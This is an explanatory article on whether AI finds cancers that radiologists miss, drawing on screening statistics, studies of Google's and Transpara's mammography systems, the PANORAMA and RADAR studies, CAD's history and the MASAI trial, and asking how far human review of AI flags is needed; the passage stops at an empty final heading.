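# AI that finds cancers radiologists miss, and whether its findings need expert review

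## How are scans read for cancer, and when does a cancer count as missed?

Cancer screening means examining people without symptoms to find tumours while they are still easy to treat. The usual test for breast cancer is the mammogram, an X-ray of the breast that a radiologist or another trained reader inspects. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now read mammograms too, and some flag cancers on scans that radiologists judged normal. Similar systems search CT scans for cancers of other organs, such as the pancreas. In almost every programme that uses such software, a human expert still decides what happens to the patient. Whether this arrangement helps or harms patients depends on how many of the software's extra flags are real cancers, which varies greatly with the rules for counting them.

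### From mammogram to recall

England invites women between 50 and 71 for a mammogram every three years. A mammographer takes two X-rays of each breast, one from above and one from the side, and readers look at the four images after the woman has gone home. According to *Your guide to NHS breast screening* (2025), a National Health Service (NHS) leaflet, about 96 women in 100 then receive a normal result. The other four get a recall, an invitation to come back for tests that confirm or dismiss a suspicion of cancer. These may include ultrasound and a biopsy, the removal of a small piece of tissue for the laboratory. One of the four has cancer.

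In the United States, one radiologist reads each mammogram and decides alone. American radiologists also recall far more women. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) includes a study of three American academic centres that recalled 11.8% of women before they introduced AI. With a single reader, the result depends heavily on which radiologist reads the mammogram. In the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures* for 2011 to 2021, more than a quarter of the American radiologists who read tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, had recall rates outside the range experts consider acceptable.

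Most European programmes use double reading, in which two readers each judge the same scan. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest it over single reading, and the NHS makes it mandatory. Under the NHS's *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024), readers may be radiologists or specially trained radiographers, and each must report at least 5,000 cases a year. Each reader examines the four images, compares them with any earlier mammograms the woman has had, and records either a normal result or a reason for recall. Local services decide whether the second reader may see the first reader's opinion. The second reader could see it at four of the five English services described in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026).

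*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a Dutch study, compares screening results with and without a second radiologist. On 99,013 mammograms, the first radiologist's recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. A second radiologist, who did not know the first one's verdict, found 82 more cancers and added 612 recalls. For every extra cancer found, six or seven women without cancer came back for tests.

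Two competent readers agree on most mammograms, but they often disagree when at least one of them wants to recall the woman. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) compared two readers' independent verdicts on each of 401,682 women. The readers agreed on 93.6% of first screens and 97.2% of later ones, but most of that agreement was on plainly normal mammograms. At least one reader wanted to recall 26,929 of the women, and the two readers disagreed on about 14,262 (53%) of those.

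Such cases go to arbitration, where a third, experienced reader or a small panel looks at the images again, with the earlier opinions to hand, and decides whether to recall the woman. (Some countries call this a consensus conference.) Some services arbitrate only disagreements, while others arbitrate every scan that one or both readers flagged. The wider rule creates much more work. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports that at two London centres, 3.9% of women went to arbitration under the narrower rule and 11.3% under the wider one.

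In Quinn and colleagues' data, the programme finally recalled 15,979 women, so nearly 11,000 women whom a reader had flagged received a normal result. According to the image-reading guidance, an arbitrator "cannot increase the sensitivity of the screen reading". Only scans that a reader has already flagged reach arbitration, so the arbitrator can dismiss false alarms, or true cancers by mistake, but cannot add a cancer that both readers passed as normal. When an AI system acts as one of the readers, its extra findings also go through arbitration.

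### The measures, worked through on 10,000 women

Suppose 10,000 women attend breast screening in England, with rates close to the real ones. The programme recalls 400 of them for further tests, which find cancer in 90. These 90 are called screen-detected cancers, and the other 310 recalls are false alarms. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high as thousands more cancers found* (2026) gives a similar detection rate of 9.0 per 1,000 for 2024/25.

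Of the 9,600 women with a normal result, 30 are diagnosed with breast cancer before their next screen is due, often because they notice a symptom. Doctors call these interval cancers. The rate of 3 per 1,000 comes from the NHS guidance on reviewing them, *Breast screening: reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers* (2024). If these are counted, 120 of the 10,000 women had cancer and 9,880 did not.

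| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | Share of screened women whom the programme calls back | 400 of 10,000 = 4% |
| Cancer detection rate | Cancers found per 1,000 women screened | 90 in 10,000 = 9 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | Share of women with cancer whom the readers flag | 90 of 120 = 75% |
| Specificity | Share of women without cancer whom the readers pass as normal | 9,570 of 9,880 = 96.9% |
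| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer | 90 of 400 = 22.5% |

Even at a specificity of 96.9%, small changes matter because women without cancer outnumber those with it by about eighty to one. A fall of one percentage point would bring back 99 more women without cancer for tests per 10,000 women screened, which is more than the number of cancers the programme finds in that group. A PPV needs a stated denominator because researchers use the term for both the share of recalls that end in a cancer diagnosis and the share of biopsies that do. In the Dutch comparison, the share under double reading was about a fifth for recalls and half for biopsies.

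### Scores and operating points

A human reader records whether to recall the patient, but an AI system produces a score, so someone has to decide which scores to flag.

Developers train a detector on old mammograms from women whose outcomes they know. The detector is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable weights, that gives each examination a score. Training compares the score with what happened to the woman, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this until cancers tend to score high and normal scans low. Google trained the system that both Kelly's and Warren's teams tested on images from 76,142 women, most of them in the UK. One part of the system rates an examination's four images together, another draws boxes around suspicious spots, and a final part combines their results to score each box. The woman's score is the highest box score.

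AI may be less accurate on images from machines that were rare in its training data. Siemens machines supplied 0.9% of the training examinations but make up 16% of the machines in the NHS programme. Warren and colleagues saw hints of weaker results on Siemens images, based on only 35 cancers.

The score ranks scans by how suspicious they are, but it is not the probability that the woman has cancer. Kelly and colleagues note that Google's scores do not convert cleanly into probabilities. Scales also differ between products. In most studies of Transpara, a commercial system from ScreenPoint Medical, scores go up to 10, while scores from a rival, ProFound AI, go up to 100.

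The operating point is the score above which the system flags a scan. Moving it changes the results without changing the software. Sossavi and colleagues tabulate a Danish simulation on 257,671 screens in which Transpara replaced one of the two readers. Per 10,000 screens, one radiologist plus the AI would have found 55 cancers and recalled 336 women with the threshold at 9.57, compared with 51 cancers and 271 recalls at 9.71. Whether finding four more cancers justifies 65 more recalls is a judgement about harms and clinic capacity that the software cannot make. Any sensitivity figure for an AI system applies to one operating point, and a developer can raise the figure by accepting more false alarms.

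### Sensitivity depends on how long one waits

The 75% sensitivity in the worked example counts cancers found up to just before the women's next mammogram. A different cutoff would change the figure, even with the same decisions by the readers. If counting stopped once the tests on the recalled women were complete, the only known cancers would be the 90 that the programme found, and sensitivity would be a meaningless 100%. If counting continued through the next round of screening, about 60 more cancers would come to light, based on the rate of roughly 6 per 1,000 in the data of Quinn and colleagues. Sensitivity would then be 90 of 180, or 50%.

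The measured sensitivity of Google's system also depends on which cancers are counted. On the mammograms of 115,973 women, Kelly and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 91.3% for screen-detected cancers alone and 54.1% for all cancers diagnosed within 39 months. The system flagged about 800 of the 876 screen-detected cancers, 84 of the 336 interval cancers and 198 of the 789 next-round cancers, for a total of about 1,082 of 2,001.

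The lower figure is more useful for judging whether AI finds cancers that radiologists miss. The 91.3% covers only cancers that the screening programme had already found. The longer count also includes the 282 cancers that the system flagged but the programme did not find at the time.

At a sensitivity of 54.1%, the system did not detect 46% of cancers. It did not overlook all of these, because some did not yet exist when the women had their mammograms, and nobody knows how many. The figure is also not comparable with one from a country that screens every year or two, where fewer cancers surface between rounds.

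English services try to work out which interval cancers a reader should have caught. At least two reviewers look at the old screening mammogram without seeing the images taken at diagnosis. They record anything suspicious and then check whether it matches the site of the tumour. According to the interval-cancer guidance, about 80% of women with an interval cancer had no visible cancer on the earlier mammogram. Another 13% had changes too subtle for most readers to detect, and 7% had a cancer that most readers would have detected.

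Among the 30 interval cancers in the worked example, that is roughly 24, 4 and 2. So the programme misses 2 cancers per 10,000 women by the strictest standard, and 90 by the loosest, which counts every interval and next-round cancer. Even the strictest standard depends on human reviewers, who know that the woman went on to develop cancer, and this can bias what they see. They may also classify a scan as "no visible cancer" when it contains a pattern that software could detect.

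### Flags that nobody followed up

Old mammograms have another weakness, the verification problem. Only recalled women had an ultrasound or a biopsy, and human readers chose whom to recall.

Suppose the software flags a mammogram from 2016 that both readers judged normal. Nobody called the woman back, so researchers can judge the flag only by what happened to her later. They count it as correct if doctors diagnosed a cancer within 39 months, and as a false alarm if her next mammogram was normal. Both classifications can be wrong. The next screen may also miss a slow-growing tumour, so a correct flag is counted as a false alarm. (Finding such a tumour might not have helped her, because some cancers would never have caused harm. Finding one of those is called overdiagnosis.) Or the cancer may have started after the scan, so a flag that was right only by luck is counted as correct. If she never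 came back and no diagnosis reached the records, the flag stays unresolved.

Studies often lack follow-up data for some women. Quinn and colleagues had no later data for 38,981 women, almost one in ten of those in their study. Kelly and colleagues replaced most of the women who lacked a later mammogram with similar women who had one. They acknowledge that this may have removed women whose circumstances make it hard to attend screening.

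Comparisons on screen-detected cancers favor the human readers, because a cancer counts as screen-detected only if a reader flags it. In the study by Warren and colleagues, at least one of the two original readers had flagged every screen-detected cancer before arbitration. An AI system can therefore find as many of these cancers as the two readers did together, but not more.

When only the AI flags a woman's scan, someone has to recall her and test her to find out whether the flag is correct. This can happen only where the AI is used in the actual reading of scans.

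### Where the AI sits, and who has the last word

Sossavi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies covering about a million screens. The studies placed AI at very different points in the workflow.

| Position of the AI | What happens | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | The AI replaces one of the two human readers | Human arbitrators, wherever the AI and the human reader disagree |
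| Additional reader | Two humans read as usual, and an AI flag triggers an extra expert review | The human reviewers |
| Triage | The AI score determines whether one or two humans read the scan | The human readers |
| On-screen support | The AI's marks appear on the radiologist's screen, and it casts no vote | The radiologist |
| Sole reader of some scans | Very low scores bring a normal result, or very high ones a recall, without a human reading | The AI, for those scans |

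When AI is the second reader, humans review its flags, but if the AI and the one remaining human both clear a scan, no other person looks at it. A few simulations dropped arbitration and recalled every woman whom either the radiologist or the AI flagged. In one, at a German centre, this could have raised the recall rate from an already unusually high 13.4% to as much as 25.5%.

Triage can also make recall the default while leaving the decision to a radiologist. In MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial, two radiologists read each scan with the top risk score of 10, and one read each of the others. The rule was to recall women in the highest 1% of risk unless the radiologist saw an obvious false positive. Joint guidelines from ten Italian scientific societies also call for using AI to determine which mammograms get one reader and which get two, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines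 on how to use breast AI*.

Only the last of the five positions removes the human reader entirely. In the simulations that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, AI would have cleared between 20% and 70% of scans by itself, and some versions also automatically recalled the women whose scans scored highest. All of these simulations used old mammograms, so the verification problem applies fully to them. The two automatic decisions also carry different risks, because doctors examine a recalled woman at a clinic and can dismiss the AI's finding, while nobody checks a woman who gets an automatic normal result until her next screen or first symptom.

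## Does AI find cancers that radiologists miss?

AI does find cancers that radiologists miss when it is tested on stored scans. Researchers run the software on old mammograms or CT scans from patients whose later diagnoses they know, then compare its results with those of human readers. In several large studies of this kind, AI flagged cancers in scans that radiologists had read as normal, and it did better than the average radiologist. It is less clear whether AI alone does better than two readers with arbitration. Some of the cancers it appears to find are also coincidences.

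To compare AI with radiologists, some researchers use the decisions radiologists originally made about the scans in their normal work. Others run a reader study, in which radiologists read a set of old scans under test conditions.

### More cancers, but more recalls

Kelly and colleagues, whose team includes Google researchers, compared Google's system with the original decisions of NHS readers on 115,973 women. The system flagged 54.1% of the women diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, while the first of the two human readers flagged 43.7%. The system was slightly worse at clearing women without cancer, with a specificity of 94.3% against the first reader's 95.2%. Per 10,000 women, it flagged 18 more women with cancer than the first reader did, and about 80 more without it.

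After the second reader and the arbitrators gave their opinions, the NHS programme recalled far fewer women than either the first reader or the AI had flagged.

| Who decides | Women flagged or recalled | Cancers among them, per 1,000 women screened | Share of flagged women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 5.5% | 7.54 | 14% |
| Google's AI alone | 6.5% | 9.33 | 14% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 4.0% | 8.03 | 20% |

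The AI flagged more of the cancers than the whole programme did, by a statistically significant margin. It caught 54% of invasive cancers, which have grown into the surrounding tissue, compared with 46% for the programme. But for every 10,000 women, the AI flagged 250 more than the programme recalled and caught 13 more cancers, which is about 18 more false alarms for each extra cancer. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI, because arbitrators had already removed many of the human readers' false alarms but none of the AI's.

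Kelly and colleagues accurately describe the AI's specificity as non-inferior to the programme's, meaning that it was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case five percentage points. But a five-point fall in specificity would add about 490 false alarms per 10,000 women. That is more than all the recalls the programme makes, so a system could more than double a clinic's recalls and still count as non-inferior.

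The choice of threshold also explains part of the gap in sensitivity. The researchers had deliberately set one that favoured finding cancers over avoiding false alarms. Their later analysis suggested that a stricter threshold, matched to human specificity, would reduce false alarms and leave the detection rate "competitive" rather than superior. A threshold chosen on old scans also may not suit new ones. When the team ran the system alongside live screening in 2023, it at first flagged more than 11% of women.

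On women's first mammograms, the AI did not have to flag more women to find as many cancers as the first reader. Among 16,104 women, it flagged 7.1%, while the first reader flagged 11.8% and the programme recalled 8.5%. The AI found 10.0 cancers per 1,000 women and the first reader found 9.19, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI probably had an advantage here because radiologists normally compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, and a spot that has not changed in three years is less worrying than a new one. They can't make that comparison at a first screen, but Google's system is unaffected because it uses only the four current images. On later screens, when radiologists had earlier images, the AI still found the most cancers but also flagged the most women.

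### Did the AI see the tumour?

The best evidence that the AI finds missed cancers is that it flagged a quarter of the interval cancers and a quarter of the next-round cancers, 282 in total. But a flag counted as correct even if the AI had marked the wrong part of the image.

Some of those 282 flags must be due to chance. The AI flagged 5.7% of the women who did not have cancer. At that rate, it would have flagged about 64 of the 1,125 women whose cancers surfaced later even if it had detected no sign of cancer. So about 220 of the flags probably reflect a real sign in the image.

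The positions of the AI's marks give a second estimate of how many flags were coincidences. Among the interval cancers that the AI flagged, it marked the correct breast in 88.0% of cases and the exact tumour in 58.1%. For next-round cancers, the figures were 85.7% and 53.1%. A random mark would land in the correct breast about half the time. Since 12% to 14% of the flags were in the wrong breast, roughly as many were probably in the correct breast by luck. This again suggests that about a quarter of the flags were coincidences.

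That leaves a sizeable group of flags in the correct breast but at the wrong spot. Some of these may also be luck. In others, the AI may have picked up a tissue pattern associated with a higher risk of cancer. Flagging such a pattern would be predicting cancer rather than detecting a tumour, though it could help in deciding who needs more frequent screening.

Doctors who recall a woman because of a mark on her mammogram will look hardest at the marked spot and, if still suspicious, biopsy it. If the tumour is elsewhere in the breast, they may find harmless tissue and wrongly reassure her. An early flag is much more likely to lead to an early diagnosis if it marks the tumour itself. Kelly and colleagues themselves argue that researchers should judge an AI system's accuracy for each breast and, ideally, for each tumour.

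The study's figures for exact location come from a small sample. Staff at two of the five screening services outlined the tumours using the patients' full records. A mark counted as a hit if the area it shared with the outline was more than a tenth of the total area the two covered, and a specialist radiologist checked the doubtful ones. Those two services had 136 interval cancers in total. If the AI flagged a quarter of these, the 58.1% is based on about 34 women. Across all types of cancer at the two services, the AI's sensitivity was 61% when any flag counted and 55.0% when it had to mark the tumour. No equivalent figure exists for the radiologists, who do not routinely mark suspicious spots in digital form. Some of their correct recalls may also have been for the wrong spot.

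Together, the percentages suggest that the AI marked the exact tumour in about one in seven interval cancers. When NHS reviewers re-examine the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers, they find visible signs in about one in five. The cancers that the AI correctly located could therefore be mostly ones that a radiologist could have seen but overlooked.

### Cancers that only one of them finds

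Before arbitration, Kelly and colleagues compared the cancers flagged by two radiologists with those flagged when AI replaced the second radiologist. The AI flagged 231 cancers that neither radiologist flagged. The second radiologist flagged 40 that neither the first radiologist nor the AI flagged.

The net gain is 191 cancers, or 1.6 per 1,000 women. But 35 of the 40 cancers that the swap would have missed were invasive or high-grade, the kinds most likely to do harm. The swap would also have increased arbitration readings by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. The 231 extra cancers found are the most that patients could gain, because Warren and colleagues found that arbitrators overruled some of the AI's correct flags.

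A Dutch study led by Suzanne van Winkel found a similar pattern with a different product, Transpara, on 42,236 mammography examinations. Hall (2025), in *Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection*, gives the results:

| Who reads | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 46.9% | 97.7% |
| AI alone | 48.6% | 97.8% |
| Two radiologists | 51.7% | 97.7% |
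| AI and one radiologist | 60.2% | 95.8% |

Here the AI, the single radiologist and the two radiologists had almost identical specificity, so the operating point cannot explain the differences in sensitivity. The AI alone was about as good as one radiologist and somewhat worse than two, but it found a different mix of cancers. Interval cancers made up 9.9% of its correct flags, compared with only 1.3% of those from double reading. That is why combining the AI with one radiologist did so well, although it would also have produced about 190 more false alarms per 10,000 women without cancer than double reading did.

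### Sixty-eight radiologists and the pancreas

Pancreatic cancer is harder for radiologists to find than breast cancer. The pancreas lies deep in the abdomen, early tumours can look almost the same as the tissue around them, and most patients have no clear symptoms until the cancer has spread. Doctors usually look for it on a CT scan taken after an injection of contrast dye.

The largest comparison is PANORAMA, which Alves, Schuurmans, Rutkowski and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection using standard of care CT scans*. They held a competition for outside developers to build the AI. More than 430 people from 46 countries contributed, and the organisers combined the three best programs into one system, according to Karolinska Institutet's *AI can detect pancreatic cancer better than radiologists* (2025). The team tested the system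 on scans the developers had never seen, from hospitals in the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway. On 391 of those scans, they compared it with 68 radiologists from 12 countries, who had a median of nine years' experience. Laboratory tests had confirmed pancreatic cancer in 144 of the patients, and the other 247 did not have it.

The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen scan with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AI's AUROC was 0.92, and the radiologists' pooled AUROC was 0.88. The measure covers every possible threshold for flagging a scan, so flagging more scans does not alone improve it.

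It is hard to tell from an AUROC how many patients are affected. OncoDaily's *Findings from the PANORAMA study* gives the counts at thresholds where the AI matched the radiologists on one kind of error, so the two can be compared on the other kind.

| Held equal | Radiologists | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity, at 73.8% | 21 cancers missed | 13 cancers missed |
| Sensitivity, at 85.6% | 65 false alarms | 48 false alarms |
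| Sensitivity, at 96.1% | 138 false alarms | 85 false alarms |

The AI therefore missed eight fewer of the 144 cancers at the same rate of false alarms. In this table, a false alarm is any flagged patient without this particular cancer. OncoDaily describes a review of five of the AI's false alarms in which every scan showed other significant disease in or near the pancreas, including a colon cancer that had spread. The patients' original radiologists had also found all five suspicious.

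### What the test conditions leave out

The radiologists in PANORAMA worked without much of the information they have in a hospital. They had no clinical history, earlier scans or laboratory results, and could not consult a colleague (Hunsaker, Osta and Virostko, 2026, *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer*). A radiologist who knows that a patient has jaundice, or has recently lost weight and developed diabetes, will study the pancreas more carefully. An earlier scan can show that a slightly widened duct is new.

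The radiologists in the test also had an advantage, because they knew they were looking for pancreatic cancer. In practice, the tumour may appear on a scan for kidney stones, when the radiologist isn't focused on the pancreas. Nobody knows whether this advantage outweighed their handicap, so the gap between the AI and radiologists could be smaller or larger in a working hospital than in the test.

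Cancer was also far more common in the test than in any real population. In the test, 37% of patients had pancreatic cancer, compared with about 1.6% of people in the high-risk families whom doctors monitor for it. When the AI gave 48 false alarms, 123 of its 171 flags, or 72%, were cancers. With the same accuracy among 10,000 people from high-risk families, it would flag about 134 with cancer and 1,900 without, so only about one flag in 15 would be right. A radiologist with the same accuracy would raise as many false alarms, so low prevalence does not by itself reverse the comparison between the AI and radiologists. But using an AI that does well in a test could still lead to many healthy people having an endoscopy and a biopsy.

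Half of the tumours in PANORAMA measured more than 30.7 mm, and only 6% were at the earliest stage, T1. Surgeons have the best chance of curing small tumours, but Hunsaker and colleagues cite earlier AI systems that found only 63% to 80% of those under 20 mm.

More recent results on small tumours are better. AuntMinnie's *AI models match physicians in pancreatic cancer detection on CT* describes software that researchers at Kobe University in Japan trained to look for both the tumour and indirect signs, such as a shrunken pancreas or a narrowed or widened main duct. On CT scans without contrast dye, the software found 86% of tumours measuring 20 mm or less, and six human readers found 41.1% on average. With dye, the figures were 98% and 82.6%. But the software also had lower specificity than the readers, so some of the gap may come from a lower threshold for flagging a scan. For tumours of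 all sizes, the software and the readers both had an AUROC of 0.99 with dye. Without it, the software had 0.93 and the readers 0.91. On scans taken before the cancer was diagnosed, a Mayo Clinic system called REDMOD had a sensitivity of 73.0% and radiologists 38.9%, according to HealthDay's *AI Model IDs Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma at Prediagnostic Stage*.

PANORAMA has the same problem with location. Its rules required each program to map suspicious areas, but Hunsaker and colleagues note that the published results include no assessment of those maps. The AI may have found the tumours, or it may have relied on the widened ducts that tumours cause. Radiologists also use widened ducts as a warning sign, but a doctor planning a biopsy needs to know where the tumour is.

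Evidence from breast screening suggests that reader studies overstate AI's advantage over radiologists. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a review that pooled 16 studies. In reader studies of standard mammograms, AI had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 for radiologists. When researchers compared AI with the decisions radiologists had originally made while screening consecutive women, the two performed about equally. The AI in PANORAMA has not yet been tested against radiologists' original decisions in this way, and its four-point lead in AUROC is smaller than the six-point lead in the mammogram reader studies.

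### Thirteen kidney cancers

RADAR, a system from the University of Cambridge, was tested in conditions closer to screening because the test included everyone in the Yorkshire Kidney Screening Trial, with cancer as rare as it normally is. No country has a national screening programme for kidney cancer, and the trial examined whether people attending a lung cancer scan could have their kidneys checked at the same time. The Cambridge team trained RADAR on more than 1,300 pairs of CT scans to find kidney tumours on low-dose images without contrast dye, the type that lung screening already uses. *Cambridge AI Detects All 13 Kidney Cancers...* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results, which appeared in *Nature Health* in December 2026.

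Among 3,999 participants, RADAR flagged all 13 people with confirmed kidney cancer and all five with benign tumours. It also flagged four of another eight people whose growths needed further assessment. The four people it missed all had growths of 18 mm or smaller. As with the pancreas, small growths are the hardest to detect and the most important to find in screening.

A perfect score on 13 cancers leaves a lot of uncertainty, because even a system that catches only three-quarters of kidney cancers would have about a one-in-forty chance of finding all 13. The specificity of 93.4% implies about 260 false alarms, or 20 for every cancer. That may be acceptable if a radiologist can dismiss most of them by looking at the same scan again, but less so if each one needs a second scan with contrast dye.

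If the trial's own readers had already found those 13, the 13 out of 13 result is also weak evidence about cancers that radiologists miss. A single 2.3 cm kidney mass that RADAR flagged and the original trial had missed is more relevant. The patient was already under medical follow-up for the mass by the time the researchers reviewed it, so the AI's finding did not change the outcome. Faisal does not report whether the mass was cancer.

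The researchers also simulated a screening pathway that includes the AI. In the simulation, the pathway reduced the cost of kidney screening by 44% and the radiation dose by 29%. The savings would come from using cheap, low-dose scans instead of full scans with dye. The trial did not measure these reductions. RADAR is still a research tool, and no health service has approved it.

### Better than which radiologist?

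People often call results like these superhuman, which can mean that AI beats the average reader, the best reader, or a team of two readers with arbitration. The evidence is different for each comparison.

There is good evidence that AI finds cancers that the average radiologist misses. Google's system was clearly more sensitive than the NHS's first readers and slightly less specific, and the PANORAMA system missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the pooled radiologists. The average radiologist is a meaningful standard because patients do not choose who reads their scans. It matters most in countries where only one radiologist reads each scan, such as the United States.

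No study here shows that AI outperforms the best radiologists. *ESR Essentials* cites a comparison across nine sets of mammograms in which an AI system outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists, while the other 39% did at least as well as the system. PANORAMA's main result compares the AI with all 68 radiologists as a group, so it doesn't show how many of them beat it. Even if the best radiologists are still better than AI, they cannot read every scan in a screening programme.

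For most of Europe, the right comparison is with two readers and arbitration, and studies that make this comparison conflict. Google's system found more cancers than the NHS's full process, but it flagged 6.5% of women, while the programme recalled 4.0%. In the Dutch study, the AI alone found fewer cancers than double reading at nearly equal specificity. Neither result supports replacing the whole team with software. In both studies, one radiologist and an AI together flagged more cancers than two radiologists, but also more healthy women. Patients benefit from the extra flags only if someone can then tell which are cancers.

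## Do the gains hold in clinical practice?

Software that does well on stored scans can still fail to improve screening, as American radiologists learned from computer-aided detection (CAD), an older kind of program that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. Today's AI systems have done better. In large programmes in Sweden, Germany and the United States, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than those working without it, and they recalled few extra healthy women. It is less certain how much of the gain is due to the AI, because only the Swedish researchers assigned women at random. When first installed, software tuned on old scans may also flag far too many new ones.

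### The precedent of computer-aided detection

The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998. In the early studies that favoured it, researchers worked in laboratories and counted how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began to pay more for mammograms read with CAD. Its use rose from less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001 to 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008.

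The first large study of CAD in ordinary clinics came out after many had already bought it. *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), a news release from the US National Institutes of Health, describes how Joshua Fenton's team followed 222,135 women at 43 facilities, seven of which introduced CAD during the study. With CAD, radiologists recalled 32% more women and 20% more women had a biopsy, but early detection did not clearly improve. The team estimated that for each additional woman diagnosed because of CAD, 156 women had a false recall and 14 had an unnecessary biopsy.

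Those results came from the first years of CAD, when radiologists were still learning to use it and most mammograms were on film. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) addressed both limitations. It compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with CAD to 129,807 that they read without it, all from 2003 to 2009.

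| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

None of these differences favoured CAD by more than chance could explain, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the result. At the time, CAD cost the United States more than $400 million a year.

CAD may even have done some harm. Among 107 radiologists who used it only some of the time, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup, but an earlier experiment also suggests harm, because radiologists were more likely to pass over a visible tumour if CAD had failed to mark it.

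The laboratory results did not carry over to clinical practice because CAD produced so many false marks. On the most optimistic estimate, CAD could reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To find it, radiologists would have to pick out one correct mark from among 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. After dismissing hundreds of marks in a row, a radiologist has little reason to take the next one seriously. The number of cancers that software can mark is therefore a poor guide to how many more cancers radiologists will find with it.

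### A randomised trial with fewer human readings

The strongest evidence on the newer systems comes from MASAI, the Swedish trial in which Transpara's score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its main outcome. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to ordinary double reading, so the radiologists could not steer easier scans towards the AI.

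A radiologist read every scan in the AI group, and two read those with the top score. Sossavi and colleagues explain that the radiologists also saw the AI's marks, but only on scans that scored 8 or higher. The trial therefore tested triage and on-screen marks together, and it provides no direct evidence about leaving scans to software alone.

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, about the reduction expected if nine in ten scans had one reader instead of two. Screening also detected more cancers in the AI group, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 under double reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel.

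This increase came with few extra false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 participants, 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. Sossavi and colleagues report that, at the same stage of the trial, the AI group had 11 more recalls and 10 more detected cancers per 10,000 women, so nearly every extra recall led to a cancer diagnosis.

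The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. Extra cancers found at screening may be overdiagnosed, so a drop in interval cancers, which are often aggressive, would be better evidence of benefit. Kristina Lång, the trial's senior author, told Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality".

The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. The ratio of these rates, 0.88, is the source of the widely repeated claim of a 12% reduction. *MASAI RCT* (2026), an announcement by ScreenPoint Medical, which sells Transpara, has the headline "12% reduction in interval cancer rate using Transpara".

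The trial does not establish that reduction. About 82 women in the AI group had an interval cancer, compared with about 93 in the other group. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about four trials out of ten. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, meaning the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI could have cut interval cancers by about a third or raised them by almost a fifth. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the range in absolute terms, from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more.

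The trial does establish non-inferiority. The margin was an interval cancer rate 20% above that of double reading, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 18% above, so the AI passed narrowly. A 20% increase would have meant three or four more interval cancers per 10,000 women. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much a programme needs to save its radiologists' time.

A standard sample-size calculation suggests that a trial would need more than a million women to confirm a true reduction of 12%. Such a trial is unlikely, so a better answer will probably have to come from pooling several trials or from national records.

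Sensitivity did improve by more than chance would explain, from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This is consistent with the uncertain result on interval cancers, because sensitivity also rises when screening finds more cancers. If the AI group had found its 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women without preventing any interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%, so most of the improvement reflects extra cancers found at screening.

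Per 10,000 women, screening with AI found 14 more cancers, and 2 fewer surfaced before the next screen. The other 12 or so would presumably have been found at a later screen or never, and whether finding them helps patients is a separate question.

MASAI is a single trial, limited to one version of one product in Sweden, where women attend screening every 18 months to two years. In a country with a three-year gap between screenings, such as England, more missed cancers would have time to surface, and the possible benefit and harm of relying on one reader would both be larger.

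### When radiologists choose whether to use AI

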